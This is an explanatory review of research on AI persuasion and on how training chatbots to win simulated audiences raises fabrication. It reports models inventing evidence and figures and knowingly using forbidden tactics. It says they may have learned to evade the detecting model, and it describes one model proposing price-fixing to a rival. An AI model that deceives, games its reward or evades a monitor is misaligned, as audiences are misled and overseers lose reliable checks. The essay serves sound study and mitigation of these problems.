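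Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether people would act on their new opinions. After a chat of about seven minutes, 14,779 British adults could sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

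The best strategy for changing opinions was not the best for getting signatures. In the second experiment, instructions to give information about the issue ranked among the best for raising support but last of eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The correlation between a condition's effects on support and on signing was only 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate link is still possible, but the poor result for information also suggests that the link is weak.

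The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from people who already supported it. A reward model trained on changes of opinion would therefore be the wrong tool for a campaign that wants signatures, or perhaps for one that wants its supporters to vote. It would give high scores to replies that win over doubters and might give a low score to a simple reminder to act.

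### How long it lasts, and who would listen

A month after the first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and their team asked participants for their opinions again. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, which is a lot for one short conversation. But the advantage of conversation over a written message had almost disappeared. The conversation's effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. Several weeks before election day, a campaign might do nearly as well by sending people a 200-word message.

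Opinions of famous politicians may also be harder to change than opinions of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential race with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. This effect was much smaller than the effects on policies in the British experiments, perhaps because voters already knew so much about both candidates.

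The biggest doubt is whether people would have these conversations outside a study. Few voters would choose to spend nine minutes hearing a chatbot's statistics about an issue like rail investment. Participants in the *Science* study needed only two turns to earn their fee and stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversations interesting, but they had all signed up for paid research. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, also recruited people through Prolific.

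In another experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and their team compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money for Save the Children, though again in text conversations with people the researchers had recruited. Political campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The experiments described here measured opinions, signatures and donations, but not votes.

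Outside a survey, a campaign has to get people to listen before it can persuade them. Its total effect is roughly

average shift among all voters = share who have the conversation × shift among those who do

Suppose a chatbot that cites many statistics moves its listeners by 10 points, but only 2% of voters stay to the end. A more entertaining one moves its listeners by 7 points and keeps 5% of voters. Averaged over all voters, the first produces a shift of 0.2 points and the second a shift of 0.35. A campaign that tested both on the public would choose the entertaining one, and would have a reason to train the next version to hold attention as well as persuade.

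## Models trained to win simulated audiences

Testing messages on real voters or shoppers is slow, so a campaign or company might use a language model to simulate the audience instead. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small chatbots to win over simulated audiences, to see whether they became less honest. They report that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. "Moloch" refers to the pressure that drives competitors into a race to the bottom. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a Language Log post, traces this use of the name to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

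### Three contests judged by film characters

The two chatbots were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were prompted to stay faithful to the source and, for the posts, to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The chatbot wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. Each character commented on both messages and chose one to buy, vote for or like.

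El and Zou trained the chatbots in two ways. The first fine-tuned them on the messages that won a majority of votes and the reasoning that led to those messages. This works like rejection sampling, with a vote in place of a reward model's score. The second, text feedback, also trained the chatbots to predict what each character wrote about each pair of messages. Unlike a vote on the whole message, a comment can single out the line that made someone want to buy. Each training run took only an hour or two on one graphics processor.

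### What the headline percentages mean

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items. The "7.5%" is the trained model's lead over a tie, so it won 57.5% of the votes. Nobody bought anything or voted in an election. These are the results for misrepresentation in sales pitches and for disinformation in campaign statements and posts:

| Task and model | Training | Votes won | Flagged before | Flagged after | Change in points |
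|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Winners | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +0.52 |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +0.36 |
| Sales, Llama | Winners | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +0.13 |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +0.32 |
| Elections, Qwen | Winners | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +1.27 |
| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +1.53 |
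| Elections, Llama | Winners | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +1.33 |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +1.33 |
| Social media, Qwen | Winners | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +2.31 |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +3.13 |
| Social media, Llama | Winners | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −1.14 |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −2.25 |

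The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The change is real, but over 95% of the trained model's posts were still not flagged as disinformation. Llama had more flagged posts before any training than Qwen had afterwards, so a poor choice of model could do more harm than training a better one for likes.

El and Zou's abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML also reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure comes from Llama trained on winners and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. The 14.0% rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Disinformation rose slightly more with Llama, by 26.2%. Only the social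 media figures come from the same trained model.

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric, which rose from 26.7% to 30.0% in Qwen's campaign statements after training on winners, and encouragement of unsafe acts, which rose from 1.60% to 1.86% in its posts with text feedback. Across all five measures, behavior worsened in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and measure. The exceptions were Llama's two results for disinformation in posts. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose even though its sales pitches won hardly any more votes.

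Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. A rate of 0.91% is about nine pitches, and 1.43% is about 15. If each set of messages is treated as a random sample, only Qwen's two rises in disinformation on social media are clearly larger than the margin of error. The small standard deviations El and Zou report come from running the detector three times, so they don't measure how much the rates would vary with new messages.

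El and Zou repeated the study with a different audience, which gives some idea of that variation. The untrained Qwen's disinformation rate was 2.70%, compared with 1.66% in the first experiment. An untrained model has no information about its audience, so the difference was presumably chance. With text feedback, Qwen reached 4.79% in both experiments. The 188.6% rise becomes about 120% when measured against the average of the two untrained rates. A reader on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of the original figure.

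### From a bombing report to a wrong death toll

GPT-4o decided which messages to flag by answering a yes-or-no question about each one. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. A correct figure that the chatbot added from elsewhere would therefore count as disinformation, while a false claim without numbers would not. For populism, GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely mean.

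One of the news articles reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained chatbot wrote that a deadly explosion had targeted the Shiite Hazara community, "injuring many and sparking outrage". After training on winners, the chatbot correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After training with text feedback, it said the bomb had killed 80.

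The middle version is better journalism than the original. If the audience likes specific figures, a chatbot trained to please it will use more of them, and each is another chance for error. El and Zou counted flagged posts rather than errors per figure, so their results don't show whether the chatbot gets a larger share of its figures wrong or just uses more figures. Either way, readers see more wrong numbers. Similarly, in the sales task, a pitch for a watch case added a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. The detail may be true, but the chatbot had no information to base it on.

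To check the detectors, people labeled 20 messages for each of the five questions. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 messages for each of four questions, and on 16 for the fifth, unsafe encouragement. That agreement is reasonable, but 20 messages per question are too few to show whether GPT-4o was equally strict about messages written before and after training.

The flagged messages also can't explain most of the votes the chatbots gained. Text feedback added flagged content to about 3.1% of Qwen's posts. Even if those posts had gone from winning half their votes to winning all of them, Qwen's vote share would have risen by only about 1.6 points, and it actually rose by 7.5. Unless the detector missed a great deal, Qwen gained votes mainly by other means. Most of the gain could probably have been had without dishonesty, although the word "bargain" suggests that winning required it.

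### Would people reward the same messages?

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's account of the study, calls the small number of simulated people a significant limitation. The choice of audience affected the results. In their second experiment, El and Zou replaced the film characters with short profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models still won more votes, but only 13 of the 20 misbehavior rates rose. Misrepresentation and populism increased in every case, while disinformation in posts fell in three of four cases.

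The simulated readers also saw only the two posts, without the article, so they couldn't penalize an invented death toll. People scrolling through a feed are often in the same position, though some will have read the news elsewhere. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication.

In a test of the sales pitches on people, 38 participants made 925 choices between a pitch from the original Llama and one from the trained version. They picked the trained version 56.2% of the time, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance calculation treats the choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, the simulation seems to have predicted average tastes well. The test didn't examine whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular. Meta's field test of ad text measured real clicks but didn't check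 whether the text was accurate.

Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than people. In the British persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were barely associated with how far people's opinions moved. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with success against a simulated juror. The tasks were very different, but a chatbot trained to persuade an easily fooled simulation could learn to lie more than would help it persuade real people.

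El and Zou reply that software may soon do much of the shopping. If a buyer's AI assistant reads the sales pitch, the real audience is a language model, and training the seller's chatbot against a language model closely matches the conditions it will work in.

### Stronger training produces more fabrication

El and Zou's training was mild. If the whole audience ranked messages the same way, a chatbot that learned perfectly to write like the better of two drafts would beat its original version only two-thirds of the time. This is because a third draft from the original would have a one-in-three chance of being better than both. Real companies can train for much longer. El and Zou also trained each chatbot on choices between its own drafts, with no rival adapting to it, so they didn't test the race to the bottom that their paper's title refers to.

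Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their chatbots, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played prosecutors in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invention easier to detect than in an open-ended argument. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, and its reward was essentially

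juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model raised a stubborn juror's belief that the defendant was guilty from 10% to 47%. After 100 training steps, it raised that belief from 10% to 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they hadn't trained on either task.

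Some of these fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues gave the chatbots fabricated claims from earlier trials and asked whether the evidence supported them. The longer a chatbot had trained, the more often it accepted such claims as true. It made more errors when it answered mid-trial as prosecutor than when it answered outside the conversation.

This experiment strengthens the case that training to win can produce dishonesty. It doesn't settle whether large models would respond the same way, because the biggest model Wei and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o mini for sales and social media, but reported only how many votes it won. OpenAI's system rejected their election data as unsafe.

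Larger models can be dishonest when they compete. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,583 emails between 13 leading models running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at price-fixing. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices for snacks and water to Gemini 3 Pro. More successful models weren't noticeably more or less honest. Nobody had trained these models to win the game, however, and their instructions didn't mention honesty. The study therefore shows that scale alone doesn't prevent such behavior, but it doesn't show what further training would do.

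### Instructions, penalties and complaints

El and Zou instructed the chatbot in its prompts to be faithful, both during and after training. The rise happened anyway because the audience's votes determined which messages the chatbot learned from, whether or not those messages followed the instruction. The experiment had no version without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped.

Wei and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt that defined 11 forbidden tactics, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority. The prompt initially reduced use of these tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Fine-tuning on honest examples reduced it further. Both effects faded once the chatbots trained on the juror's belief. The chatbots sometimes correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning just before using it.

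Changing the reward worked better:

reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

A lie that raises the juror's belief by 20 points earns a reward of 0.2 but incurs a penalty of 0.3, so its net reward is negative. After 200 training steps, the smaller model used 57% fewer forbidden tactics and the larger one 55% fewer. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini raised these reductions to 72% and 61%. The more honest models gained less persuasive power. With the penalty but without those examples, the models' effect on the juror grew by 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% for models trained on persuasion alone with the basic prompt.

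The penalty counts the kinds of tactic used, so inventing ten facts is penalized no more than inventing one. That may help explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood. The same Qwen model played the juror, detected the forbidden tactics during training and measured the final results, so some of the improvement could come from learning to avoid detection by that model. Training the prosecutors to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they kept fabricating about as much as before.

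A platform usually can't retrain its sellers' chatbots and often can't check their claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace where chatbots with no special training wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the chatbots invented attributes in 63% to 80% of listings, even though they were told to be honest. These rates are far higher than El and Zou's, perhaps because the chatbots could see their rivals' claims and knew only some of their own product's features.

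The researchers' remedy lowers a seller's reputation, and with it future sales, when complaints exceed the level that an honest seller would get by mistake:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Here c sets the overall severity, and reputation runs from 0 to 1. Sellers with a complaint rate of 7.5% or less receive no penalty. At 17.5%, a top-rated seller loses 0.46c and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28c. The penalty is steeper for trusted sellers because the simulation assumes that buyers scrutinize them less, so each complaint is a sign of more undetected lies.

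Yang and colleagues also added a short reminder to the chatbot's prompt whenever its reputation fell, telling it to reconsider what might have lost it sales. With both measures, the chatbots fabricated much less than when lying had no consequences. The approach depends on buyers discovering that they have been misled. Someone who buys a speaker falsely advertised as waterproof will find out when it gets wet, but a reader who believes that a bomb killed 80 people when it killed 78 has no reason to complain.
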